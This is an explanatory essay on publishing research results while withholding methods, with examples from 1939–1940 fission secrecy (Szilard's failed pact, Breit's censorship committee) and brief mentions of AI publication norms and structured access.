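# Publishing a result but not its method: partial disclosure of dangerous research, from nuclear fission to AI

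## What partial disclosure is, and what a result gives away

Partial disclosure means publishing a research result while withholding some or all of the method. The choice arises mainly in dual-use research, which is research whose findings can be used for good or harm. For example, a study of how a virus spreads may help doctors, but it may also help someone who wants to start an epidemic. Physicists had to decide what to publish about nuclear fission in 1939, virologists about bird flu in 2011, and AI developers about language models in 2019. When researchers or journals withhold information without being legally required to, they are practicing self-censorship. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Call for Self-Restraint in Disclosure of Sensitive Information*, the analyst Dallas Boyd argued in 2011 for this kind of restraint over new legal restrictions. He thought the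 greatest obstacle was that nobody had settled how harmful the information is.

A group with a dangerous finding has to decide what to say, to whom, and when. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, treat the options as a spectrum from full publication to silence, and point out that an AI team can release its insights, detailed results, code, data and finished tools separately. The result is the fact that something is possible, and how well or cheaply the group can do it. The method is the information that lets another competent group achieve the same result. The two are not completely separate, because a result carries some information about its method.

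### The layers of a finding

Suppose a bakery has found a way to make a loaf that stays fresh for thirty days. The finding has five layers: that long-lasting bread is worth working on, that such a loaf is possible, that it lasts thirty days and costs a penny more than an ordinary one, that the fermentation keeps it fresh, and the full recipe, including the yeast strain, temperatures and times.

Suppose a rival bakery knows none of this. It has twenty ideas for new products, four places to look for each (for bread, these are the flour, the fermentation, the oven and the wrapping), and fifty variants to test in each place, so it faces 4,000 trials. Learning which idea is worth pursuing cuts the number to 200.

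Learning that the loaf exists doesn't rule out any of those 200 trials, but it may help the rival more than anything except the recipe. Suppose the rival had thought there was a one in ten chance that any of the 200 would work. Nine times out of ten it would run all 200 for nothing, and the other time it would find the answer after about 100, so it would run roughly 1,900 trials for each success. Once it knows that one of them works, it can expect to run about 100. This help, which rivals get from learning that a thing is possible before they know how to do it, is the feasibility signal. The more the rivals doubted that the thing was possible, the larger the signal. If the rival had already put the chance at nine in ten, it would have expected to run about 123 trials for each success, and the news would have saved it less than a fifth of them.

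The performance figure narrows the search again. If the rival knows that any good enough wrapping would cost far more than a penny, it can rule out wrapping, which leaves 150 candidates and an average search of about 75. If the bakery names fermentation, 50 candidates remain and the average search falls to about 25. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a bakery could keep its recipe secret and still spare a rival most of the search.

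The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), drew similar distinctions between "data hazards", such as a blueprint; "idea hazards", where a general idea is enough to guide a well-prepared developer; and "attention hazards", where pointing to one possibility among many spares an adversary part of a vast search. The mathematician Norbert Wiener made the strongest claim for the feasibility signal in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He wrote that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer", and that the one atomic secret that might have been worth keeping was that a bomb was possible at all. Wiener's fifty per cent is a figure of speech, and the arithmetic in the bakery example suggests that no single fraction could hold for every problem.

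Even disclosing only the question, the outermost layer, has done harm. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recounts that when the Geneva protocols repudiated biological weapons, Japan concluded that Western powers thought such weapons useful and began its own programme. American worry about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start one too, although neither Japan nor al-Qaeda had learned a method from these warnings.

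How useful a layer is also depends on who receives it. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who can apply a piece of knowledge but could not have discovered it. The word "fermentation" is very useful to an industrial bakery with a laboratory, but it doesn't help a home baker, who needs the recipe and perhaps a lesson as well. Lewis and colleagues add that when a project needs several pieces of knowledge, the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous to release, and that this piece may be tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists seldom write down. A group deciding what to redact therefore has to ask which piece its most likely rivals lack, rather than look for whatever resembles a recipe.

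### The forms of withholding

Withholding a method creates lead time, the time between a discovery and the moment others can use it. This lead time ends with independent rediscovery, when another group finds the method through its own work. The Partnership on AI, a multi-stakeholder organisation that has worked on publication norms, acknowledges that in many cases restricted release will not prevent harmful use permanently, but it makes misuse harder and allows time to prepare. Whether that time outweighs the drawbacks of withholding depends largely on what defenders can do with it.

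The simplest option is delay, where the group withholds the whole finding for a while and then publishes all of it. It may wait until safeguards are ready or a competitor is close to the same result, release weaker versions first, or commit to a date. In computer security, delay usually goes with coordinated disclosure, which means first telling those who can fix a weakness, then telling the public after an agreed interval. This only works if somebody can fix the weakness. The Partnership on AI gives the example of realistic fake video, where the weakness is in human eyesight and there is no vendor to warn.

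Redaction means publishing a result while withholding the method, or the most dangerous part of it. RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats, sets out a procedure for this in its *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025). Researchers score their study from one to five for the likelihood of misuse and again for the consequences, and the organisation's leadership uses the scores in deciding what to release. A study that scores three and two is classed as "intermediate risk", and the Center advises publishing its results without the methodology or the sensitive datasets. The Center warns that such scoring is crude at the bottom of the scale, where chances of one in a hundred and one in ten thousand can receive the same score.

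*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how easily public posts can influence AI search, is a small current example of partial disclosure. The researchers published their measurements because, they argued, defenders need them to judge the problem and manipulators can already buy the know-how. But they said they would not release the templates that generate the posts.

In private circulation, the group sends the full finding to chosen colleagues and releases nothing to the public. Little besides the colleagues' discretion then protects the finding. One expert whom the Meselson Center consulted remarked that information is very difficult to control once a government has it, even on a need-to-know basis. Sharing a finding too narrowly also delays research. Wiener recalled an equation that arose in three separate wartime projects, each closed to the others, so three teams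 had to solve it independently. He put the delay at six months to a year, and probably more.

Managed access gives the method only to vetted people under stated conditions. A loosely related approach lets people use something without giving them the thing itself. Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) describes how an AI developer can let outsiders work with a system while controlling who uses it and for what, and preventing them from altering or copying it.

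A researcher who makes a sealed deposit reveals nothing but its date. The French Academy of Sciences has accepted sealed packets since 1735, and Edgardo Carosella and Pierre Buser, writing in Pour la Science (2013), count more than 18,000 up to 2012. Under the Académie des sciences' *Règlement des plis cachetés* (2004), a deposit fixes the date of a discovery without publication and confers no patent rights. The author need not give it a title and may ask for it to be opened after two years; the Academy may open it after a hundred. Other researchers can miss important work in the meantime. The mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin, serving in the French army, deposited a paper on random motion in February 1940 and died a few months later. Mathematicians recognised him as a forerunner only after the Academy opened it in 2000. As a modern substitute, the Partnership on AI suggests publishing a cryptographic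 hash, a short string that a computer derives from a document and that nobody can in practice match with a different document. When the document appears, anyone can recompute the string and confirm that the author had the document on the earlier date.

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that shows a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Researchers can use one to let outsiders check a result while keeping the method secret. Rivals still learn that the result is feasible, and if anything the proof strengthens that signal, since they no longer have to wonder whether the claim is true.

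### The basic arguments

The argument for partial disclosure is that much of a publication's benefit comes from its result. People at risk need to know that a danger exists, which often doesn't require publishing the method. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that an altered mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice. Lewis and colleagues relate that some experts thought the paper did a service by showing that vaccine alone would not be a sufficient defence against smallpox, which prompted work on drugs. The team published in full, but the result alone would have given that warning. Publishing a result also earns researchers credit, and few would volunteer to withhold anything without that credit. Outsiders can sometimes check a claim without seeing the method, by testing the product, inspecting the work under managed access, or using a cryptographic proof.

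Critics object that few people can check a result published without its method. In 2013 researchers announced a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins supposedly could not neutralise, and obtained permission to publish without its genetic sequence. The omission severely limited the number of groups able to work on a remedy. Lewis and colleagues report that when other laboratories received strains of the organism, their tests contradicted the original findings on both the sequence and the antitoxins. Rivals, meanwhile, learn that the result is possible whatever the group redacts, and Bostrom notes that an adversary who detects an attempt at concealment may infer that the idea is valuable and invest more in it. The last objection is that withholding a method gives power to those who hold it, because they can use it while others cannot. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that openness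 lets outsiders see what laboratories are working on, which they need to hold them to account.

### Safety, priority and profit

A group may publish an impressive result without its method to prevent harm or to stay ahead of its competitors, and the public record can look the same in both cases. The packets in the Academy's archive looked alike from the outside but were sealed for different reasons. In 1701 Jean Bernoulli deposited solutions to a mathematical problem, to be kept sealed until his brother and rival had published his own. Another depositor wrote that he feared the workman building his machines would divulge the design. The physiologist Étienne-Jules Marey deposited a technique for training marksmen in 1885 so that only the French army would benefit. A law of 1844 removed one motive by providing that a sealed deposit could not establish priority over a patent.

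AI research has the same ambiguity. Miles Brundage and colleagues wrote in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that when AI researchers of the time withheld results, the usual reason was intellectual property, such as not wanting to be "scooped". They warned against citing misuse as an excuse when the real concern was competitiveness, and asked those who adopt new restrictions to state their reasons publicly. The Partnership on AI lists the same abuse among the ways publication norms could go wrong. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a four-level disclosure ladder that accommodates both information hazards and commercial confidentiality. This suits companies, which have to deal with both, but outsiders cannot tell from a paper's level alone which concern put it there.

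A group's conduct is probably better evidence of why it withholds a method than the reasons it gives. A group worried about harm should be willing to share the method with people who could build a defence, even if they work for a competitor, and to say what would have to change before it publishes. It should also be willing to publish methods that are valuable but harmless. A group protecting its profits has reason to avoid all three. Motives are hard to judge when a company's most dangerous method is also its most profitable, because caution and self-interest are then both reasons to keep it secret.

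## Szilard's attempt to stop publication on fission, 1933 to April 1939

In the spring of 1939 a few physicists, most of them refugees from fascism, tried to get laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark to stop publishing on nuclear fission. Their leader, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian living in New York, had worried about nuclear explosives since 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. The attempt failed in early April 1939, when a laboratory in Paris declined to join.

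### Why the number of neutrons mattered

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus into two lighter ones. A neutron can split a uranium nucleus because neutrons have no electric charge, so the nucleus does not repel them. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the chemical evidence for fission in Berlin in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained it. A single fission releases an enormous amount of energy for one atom, but an experimenter who has to supply a neutron for every fission uses far more energy making neutrons than the fissions release.

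A chain reaction would overcome this. If a nucleus releases neutrons when it splits, they can split other nuclei, which release more. Suppose each fission releases n neutrons on average, and a fraction p of them cause another fission, while the rest escape or are absorbed by nuclei that don't split. Each fission then leads to n × p more. The reaction dies out if n × p is below one and grows if it is above one. If it were two, about eighty doublings would be enough to split a kilogram of uranium.

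In January 1939 nobody knew whether fission released any neutrons. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, call this the key question once physicists had confirmed that fission was real. Whether a chain reaction is possible depends on n, the average number of neutrons released per fission. If n is one, a chain reaction is impossible in practice because some neutrons always escape. If n is two, more than half of the neutrons have to split another nucleus, and if n is 3.5, 29 per cent is enough. The true figure is about 2.5.

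Fission is an awkward case for partial disclosure because the dangerous part of the finding was the result. A rival who learned how many neutrons each fission released did not need to know how anyone had measured it. Withholding only the method would have protected very little, and Szilard wanted to withhold the entire papers.

### The secret patent

Szilard left Germany in the spring of 1933 and went to London. That September he read that Ernest Rutherford, then the leading nuclear physicist, had called talk of atomic power "moonshine". In *Reminiscences* (1968), Szilard recalled realising, as he crossed a London street, that an element that absorbed one neutron and gave off two could sustain a chain reaction. He had read a novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities, so he could picture where this might lead. He did not know of any such element, and his first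 candidate, beryllium, did not work.

In the spring of 1934 Szilard applied for a British patent on the idea. The historian Alex Wellerstein explained in a 2014 interview for MIRI, a research institute looking into early efforts to avert predicted problems, that physicists of Szilard's generation had begun to use patents to assert control over their work. Patents normally make inventions public, and British law let an inventor keep one secret only by assigning it to the government. Szilard explained his ideas in person at the War Office's research department in Woolwich, but in October 1935 Coombes, its director of artillery, wrote that the War Office saw no reason to keep the specification secret. The Admiralty accepted the patent, and it became secret in 1936.

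According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard had warned the government of a small but real chance of bombs "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs". None of the mechanisms he was then considering could have worked, so in December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. Five weeks later, having heard about fission, he cabled to cancel the withdrawal. The patent stayed secret until September 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The Ministry of Supply had told him that June that it saw no reason to keep the restrictions.

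A patent could not stop others from making the same discovery, so Szilard also wanted an agreement among scientists. In 1935 he wrote to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, proposing that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share results in the "dangerous zone" only with each other. He expected that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Weart reports that leading British physicists had little enthusiasm for the idea. They thought the chain reaction unworkable and suspected that Szilard wanted to make money from his patents. They also believed that secrecy would slow science and corrupt it by shielding results from criticism.

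In 1936 Szilard wrote to John Cockcroft, a Cambridge physicist, that he did not regard his patents as his own property and that men such as Cockcroft, James Chadwick, Frédéric Joliot and Enrico Fermi should decide what to do with them. He declined to speak about slow neutrons at a Cambridge physics club. He thought some of his unpublished observations pointed to a heavy form of the neutron, and he felt "it might be better not to publish anything on such a dangerous subject", though he admitted in the same letter that he was quite likely exaggerating.

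The British physicists had a fair case for continuing to publish. Szilard was right that a chain reaction was possible in principle, but until fission was discovered, he was wrong about every specific way of producing one. Someone judging him on his specific claims in 1936 had little reason to stop publishing.

### Columbia and Paris

Szilard heard about fission in January 1939 from Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian physicist, at Princeton. He wrote in a letter, quoted in the US Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, that the discovery might lead to large-scale energy and radioactive elements, and "unfortunately also perhaps to atomic bombs". He later explained in a draft memoir, *America 1938 through November 1940*, that if fission released neutrons, he wanted America, Britain and France to keep that fact to themselves, in case Germany built a bomb first and used it in the coming war.

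Fission was already public. Fermi, who had recently fled Italy for Columbia University, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr discussed it at a conference in Washington on 26 January, and a local newspaper put it on the front page two days later. The earliest printed link between fission and explosives that Badash and colleagues found is a Science News Letter article of 11 February, which told readers not to believe prophecies that the world might be "blown to bits". A rival could therefore have known that the subject was worth pursuing, but nobody had published whether a chain reaction looked feasible.

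Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, a Columbia physicist, to tell Fermi that this work should stay secret. Rabi reported that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask why, Fermi said there was only a remote possibility of a chain reaction, which he put at ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it. Szilard later wrote that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming one would happen and taking precautions. Fermi also thought publication was basic to scientific morality. He did take some interest in the military side, and in March he went to Washington to brief army and navy officers on the research.

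On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot, whose Paris group was the other one likely to look for the neutrons. Szilard explained that if fission released more than one neutron, a chain reaction might lead to bombs that would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments". He added that some physicists in New York were discussing whether to stop publication but had not decided anything, and that he would cable if they did.

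Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, saying that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was. He did not mention secrecy. Joliot now knew that he had competition, and had good reason to think that Fermi would publish. Weeks went by without a cable. Lew Kowarski, who worked with Joliot and Hans Halban, recalled that the three of them assumed the idea of secrecy had been abandoned and "simply published".

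At Columbia, meanwhile, Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor friend and rented a gram of radium. He had to detect a few neutrons from fission among the many more needed to cause it, so he put the radium inside a block of beryllium, which then gave off only slow neutrons. Any fast neutrons therefore had to come from the uranium. He and Walter Zinn ran the experiment on 3 March and saw fast neutrons within an afternoon. Fermi's group borrowed the same source and found them too, by a different method. The Columbia physicists estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible.

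German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, and the next day the Columbia physicists sent their papers to the Physical Review. Three days later, in Washington, Szilard and his fellow Hungarian Edward Teller argued with Fermi about whether to publish them. Fermi disliked secrecy, but said that this was a democracy and he would go along with the majority. He agreed to have the journal delay printing indefinitely.

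Before they left Washington, they learned that Joliot's group had reported in Nature that fission releases neutrons. Fermi said there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. He also thought the Americans could still persuade Joliot to stop publishing by withholding their own results, since they would see his results and he would not see theirs. But this would work only if Joliot needed the American results, and within three weeks his group had its own estimate of the number. Fermi and Szilard left the decision to George Pegram, the chair of the physics department, who took some time to make it.

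### The pact and its terms

Without waiting for Pegram, Szilard and his friend Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré who knew Halban well, drafted a cable to Halban. Weisskopf signed it on 31 March. It proposed a pact under which physicists would go on sending papers to journals as usual, but the journals would hold them until it was certain that there were no harmful consequences to fear. In the meantime the physicists would send their manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark.

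The arrangement combined private circulation with something like the French Academy's sealed packets, since a journal's date of receipt would establish who had made a discovery first. It improved on the 1935 proposal because scientists would lose less by keeping quiet. But the cable did not specify who would decide that the danger had passed.

The same day, Weisskopf cabled Patrick Blackett, a leading British physicist, citing a "remote but not negligible chance of grave misuse in Europe". Blackett and Cockcroft promptly agreed to support the plan, and expected Nature and the Royal Society to cooperate. Wigner asked Paul Dirac to help, telling him the matter was rather urgent because American physicists who held back alone would lose out to those who published.

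In the United States the group won over Maurice Goldhaber in Illinois and John Tate, who edited the Physical Review and saw nearly every important American physics paper. It also got a promise from physicists at the Carnegie Institution in Washington, who had found different, harmless neutrons that fission fragments give off some seconds after fission.

Bohr agreed too, without much conviction. He doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion. In February he had suggested that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, and in April he told colleagues at Princeton that separating enough of it "would take the entire efforts of a country". He also thought that physicists could hardly keep an important result from military experts. He still drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to check with him before publishing anything, but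 apparently did not post it straight away.

### Why Joliot refused

Joliot, Halban and Kowarski replied around 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. They had learned that Science Service, an American news agency, had told the press about the Carnegie work on 24 February. Szilard cabled back that the Carnegie neutrons were harmless and that the Carnegie group had promised to cooperate. He asked whether the French would delay their papers. Joliot answered that he had studied the question and that his opinion was "to publish now".

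Joliot's refusal was partly due to a misunderstanding. In March, Science Service had wrongly described the French discovery as a confirmation of the Carnegie result, so the main fact seemed to be public already in America. Weart, in a caption, gives this error as the reason for the refusal. Its influence is hard to measure, but it was probably not decisive, because Joliot held to his decision after Szilard had corrected the mistake.

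Joliot explained himself in a letter of 19 April. He wrote that he had been among the first to understand Szilard's reasons and that he agreed with the principle of a pact. But he said a pact had to cover every laboratory that might take up the question to be effective, and this one did not. Newspapers and journals in France and abroad had also already explained clearly what fission could mean for energy. He wrote that these were his only reasons.

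Weart collects other reasons for refusing that Joliot's colleagues later remembered. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy. If the French kept quiet and someone else published, they would lose the credit and perhaps the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact when, as far as they could tell, only two Central European refugees on the fringes of Columbia were behind it. Weart thinks they might have taken the proposal more seriously if it had come from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American. They also doubted that copies could pass privately among four countries without reaching the Germans and Soviets.

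The French were as alarmed by Hitler as Weisskopf was, but they judged a bomb to be many years away, if it was possible at all. Physicists then pictured a bomb as tons of natural uranium, and Weart notes that on that assumption the French were right. Nobody had seriously considered separating a substantial quantity of uranium-235. Nuclear power seemed much closer, and the French thought the pact meant giving up this valuable prize to prevent a remote danger.

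Pegram then decided that Columbia should publish. According to Weart, he did not know how many people Szilard's friends had recruited. Szilard recalled instead that Rabi had mistakenly concluded the secret was out after finding that Goldhaber, in Illinois, knew about the Columbia results. Szilard himself had told Goldhaber and sworn him to secrecy. The Physical Review printed the Columbia papers on 15 April, among them Szilard and Zinn's *Instantaneous Emission of Fast Neutrons in the Interaction of Slow Neutrons* (1939).

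### What publication set off

On 7 April the French sent Nature a second paper, which estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons. It appeared on 22 April, and governments began to hear about it within days.

In Germany, scientists then made two separate approaches to the government. Georg Joos, a physicist at Göttingen, wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, which held a conference on 29 April. The participants decided to secure all the uranium in Germany, and Abraham Esau, who headed the conference, banned exports of uranium compounds. On 24 April Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, chemists in Hamburg, wrote to the War Office about a possible explosive. By the summer the army had an independent office for nuclear research. Badash and colleagues quote the judgment that Germany was the only world power with a military office devoted entirely to the uses of fission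 when war broke out.

In Britain, George Thomson, a physicist at Imperial College, thought the paper vitally important and warned the government. On 26 April a minister asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to obtain as much Belgian uranium as they could. The evidence for a Soviet reaction is weaker. Weart writes that news of the French work may have prompted Igor Kurchatov and others to write to the Soviet Academy of Sciences about uranium. Badash and colleagues are more confident that Soviet scientists reacted, and cite a report that the physicist Igor Tamm told students the French work meant a bomb could destroy a city.

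The French estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission was too high, which may have made the paper more alarming. A chain reaction looks fairly easy at that figure and marginal at Columbia's figure of two. The timing also supports Szilard's side of the argument with Fermi. The first French paper, in March, had disclosed that fission releases neutrons, but the April paper, which gave the number, prompted German and British scientists to go to their governments. Fermi was probably wrong to think that nothing was left to keep secret after the March paper.

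The pact might have gained months of lead time, though hardly years, because independent rediscovery was so quick. Months could still have mattered with war coming in September. Weart points out that few laboratories had the skill, the radioactive source and the interest to do the experiment. But Columbia and Paris found the neutrons within weeks of each other, and on 23 March Cockcroft cabled Pegram to report a measurement of more than one neutron for each one absorbed. C. P. Snow, then editor of the British magazine Discovery, wrote on the eve of war that there was no secret, because every large laboratory on earth would get the same results.

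### How near the pact came to holding

Weart writes that Szilard and his friends came "within an inch of success". By early April they had the agreement of the main American groups, the editor of the Physical Review, two leading British physicists and Bohr, and they expected the British journals to follow. Only the French had not agreed. A few accidents also hurt the effort. For example, Szilard did not send a promised cable until the end of March, and Fermi did not mention secrecy in his own letter.

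The physicists were close to an agreement, but it might not have kept the secret. Fermi had joined reluctantly and already wanted to leave, and Pegram had not made up his mind. The pact also left out Germany and the Soviet Union. It could delay physicists there only if they failed to make the measurement themselves and never saw a copy of the manuscripts.

One refusal was enough to end Szilard's attempt because the secret was essentially a single number, which the French could measure. Once they published it, other laboratories that stayed silent would have given up credit for their own work without keeping anything from Germany. Each laboratory had reason to stay silent only if the others did, and Szilard could not enforce silence or compensate those who lost by it.

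Szilard wrote to Joliot again on 5 July. He regretted that they had not managed to arrange a common policy, but thought that "the really dangerous questions" had not yet come up. If they did, he wrote, physicists might still be able to halt certain kinds of publication and set up a "second line of defense". American physicists did this in 1940.

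## The physicists' censorship committee of 1940 and the papers it held back

Physicists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September 1939, five months after Szilard's attempt at a voluntary pact had failed. Physicists in the United States and the Soviet Union, which were still neutral, kept publishing almost as freely as before. In the spring of 1940 American physicists set up a censorship committee, though no law required it. The committee kept important papers out of print until after the war, but it is much less clear whether this slowed anyone else's work.

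### Silence in the countries at war

Joliot had refused the pact in April, but his team stopped publishing once France was at war. According to *French atomic reactor* (Europhysics News, 2009), the physicists left a sealed letter with the French Academy of Sciences. Delime's thesis (2022) identifies it as packet 11,620, deposited on 30 October 1939. The Academy opened it in August 1948, at Kowarski's insistence.

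The packet contained a paper on the team's experiments with uranium oxide and water, which had not produced a growing chain reaction. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily than fast ones do, so experimenters combine uranium with a moderator, a material whose light atoms slow neutrons in collisions. A good moderator absorbs very few neutrons. Joliot, Halban and Kowarski concluded that a uniform mixture of natural uranium and ordinary hydrogen would almost certainly never work. They listed three remedies: enriching the uranium in uranium-235, keeping the uranium and the moderator in separate pieces, or using heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen.

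That September Kowarski had also found a way to calculate the reproduction factor k, the quantity n × p that has to be above one for a chain reaction to grow. Delime notes that the literature usually credits the resulting equation to Fermi, because the French published nothing during the war. The French had feared in April 1939 that silence would lose them credit in this way.

In Britain in the spring of 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls worked out that enough uranium-235 could be isolated for a bomb. This was probably the most dangerous British result of the period, and it never went to a journal. Weart lists it among the unpublished discoveries, and it led to the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. Halban and Kowarski fled to England that June and continued their work in Cambridge. Enerzine, a French news site, describes a secret paper from October 1941 on the components of a reactor, which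 archivists at the Royal Society found only decades later.

German physicists sent their reports to the Army Ordnance Office, which distributed them to those it thought needed to know (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024, *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*). This left the United States as the only country whose publications a German physicist could still hope to find useful.

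Szilard had hoped the American government would handle secrecy. He and Albert Einstein had prompted it to form a committee on uranium in October 1939, under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. Szilard suggested to Briggs that young physicists who gave up publication should be compensated, perhaps from a special fund that added to their university salaries, because physicists without a reputation could not be asked to make that sacrifice for nothing. The committee did very little. At a meeting in late April 1940, Admiral Harold Bowen, an observer, suggested that the scientists jointly impose on themselves whatever censorship they thought necessary.

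### What the withheld papers would have told a rival

By then Szilard had begun withholding research, starting with his own. In February 1940 he finished a long paper calculating how a nuclear reactor would behave and concluding that there was a strong possibility of making one work. He sent it to the Physical Review and asked the editor to delay printing until further notice. A rival would have learned from it that a careful physicist thought a reactor feasible, and could have started from his calculations.

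Weart thinks Szilard's paper would surely have greatly stimulated reactor work in various countries. However, he records that physicists in France, Germany and the Soviet Union reached its central conclusion, that a reactor would work with a suitable moderator, between June 1939 and February 1940. Werner Heisenberg sent the German army a two-part report on reactor design in December 1939 and February 1940. Szilard's paper might have encouraged these groups and saved them some calculation, but it would not have given them the idea. Physicists in New York, Paris and Germany were keeping much the same conclusion secret from one another.

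In late April Szilard persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student working with Fermi, to hold back his doctoral thesis on how uranium absorbs neutrons, which was already in proof. Its measurements would have helped a rival calculate how many neutrons a reactor would lose in the uranium, though they would not have settled whether a reactor could work. Anderson was the kind of junior physicist Szilard had described to Briggs, without an established reputation and with the most to lose by waiting to publish.

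Anderson and Fermi had meanwhile measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. Carbon, in the form of graphite, looked like the most convenient moderator because factories already made it by the ton, but it would work only if it absorbed almost no neutrons. Physicists express absorption as a cross section, the effective target area that each nucleus presents to a passing neutron, so a smaller area means less absorption. In April 1940, using about four tons of graphite, Anderson and Fermi measured 3.0 millibarns, which was encouragingly small. A rival would have learned from this number alone that graphite was worth pursuing.

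Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result, and recalled that Fermi "really lost his temper" and thought the request absurd. George Pegram, who had decided in favour of publication a year earlier, had second thoughts and asked Fermi to keep the result secret. Fermi did so.

*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the official history better known as the Smyth Report, recounts that the measurement soon strengthened the case for more funding in the United States. In June 1940 an advisory group recommended about $40,000 for further measurements and $100,000 for materials for a larger experiment. Until then the army and navy had provided $6,000. The same measurement might have helped German physicists make their case to the German army.

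In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper called "Atomic Energy from U238". Turner pointed out that uranium-238, the common form that slow neutrons do not split, should turn into a new element in a few steps after absorbing a neutron. He predicted that this element, later named plutonium, would undergo fission. Weart writes that Turner had, without realising it, described the easiest route to a bomb. A country with a working reactor could make plutonium there and separate it chemically, without having to sort uranium atoms by weight.

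Turner remarked to Szilard that it was "a little difficult to figure out the guiding principle" of the secrecy, since newspapers had just widely reported the separation of uranium isotopes. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret and implied an official move to withhold such work. There was no such move yet, but Turner asked the Physical Review to delay publication.

These papers were more dangerous together than separately. Turner's idea was of little use without a reactor, and a reactor that ran on natural uranium needed a moderator. Someone who read the reactor calculations, the carbon measurement and Turner's paper would have seen the outline of a complete route to a bomb, but an editor who read just one might have taken it for a specialised piece of physics.

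### The letter that appeared in June

On 15 June 1940 the Physical Review printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had bombarded uranium with neutrons and found neptunium, the next element after uranium. This was the first step in the sequence Turner had predicted. According to Weart, McMillan and Abelson had not seen the connection between their work on new elements and fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested the letter's publication.

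The letter shows how much the arrangement had depended until then on Szilard hearing about a paper in time. John Tate, the editor of the Physical Review, had supported the 1939 pact, but he had no procedure for asking a specialist whether a result was sensitive. McMillan and Abelson had not noticed the military use of their finding, so they could not be expected to censor it.

The letter may have given away most of what Turner's paper would have. Ball (2004) argues in *Out in the open* that plutonium was an obvious next step after neptunium, and two other groups thought of it within about seven months of Turner. When Halban and Kowarski reached London that summer, they wrote a summary of their work that ended with the hope that uranium-238, after capturing a neutron, might become a new nucleus capable of fission. The Smyth Report cites a letter of December 1940 in which John Cockcroft suggested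 investigating plutonium. Neither case shows what German physicists knew, but withholding Turner's paper probably did not keep the idea from well-informed physicists for long.

### How Breit's committee worked

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a committee to control publication systematically. He had discussed secrecy at length with Szilard and Wigner. He made the proposal at a meeting of the physical sciences division of the National Research Council, where he had a seat because he had recently joined the Council's parent body, the National Academy of Sciences.

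The sources disagree about when Breit made his proposal. The Smyth Report places it at the division's meeting in April 1940 and says the committee was set up "a little later that spring", while Weart dates the proposal to around the beginning of June. Breit may well have raised the idea in April and started writing to journals in June. Both accounts place his proposal before the neptunium letter appeared, so the protests over the letter probably helped him win support rather than giving him the idea.

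The resulting Reference Committee, under the mathematician Luther Eisenhart, covered every field of possible military interest. Breit chaired its first subcommittee, on uranium, whose other members were Jesse Beams, Briggs, Pegram, Harold Urey and Wigner. Breit told Weart (1975), in the interview *Gregory Breit*, that he had named the subcommittee after isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium. He also recalled that, because there was some prejudice against Szilard, he did not add him to the physicists he consulted. Szilard therefore had no formal part in the censorship, although he had argued for it longest.

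An editor who was unsure about a paper sent it to Breit, directly or through Eisenhart. Breit usually mailed copies to all the members of the subcommittee, who considered whether it was safe to publish, and then he told the editor the outcome. The journal printed the paper if they thought it harmless and otherwise held it, while the subcommittee circulated it privately to a limited number of people working on the subject. Breit told editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, perhaps as a book, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

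Much of Breit's plan came from Szilard's 1939 plan, including the private circulation of papers and the use of a journal's date to protect priority. The cable to Paris had not specified who would decide which papers were dangerous, so Breit added a named group to do this. He also worked through editors, who could stop a paper even if its authors had never heard of the problem, so he did not need a separate promise from every laboratory.

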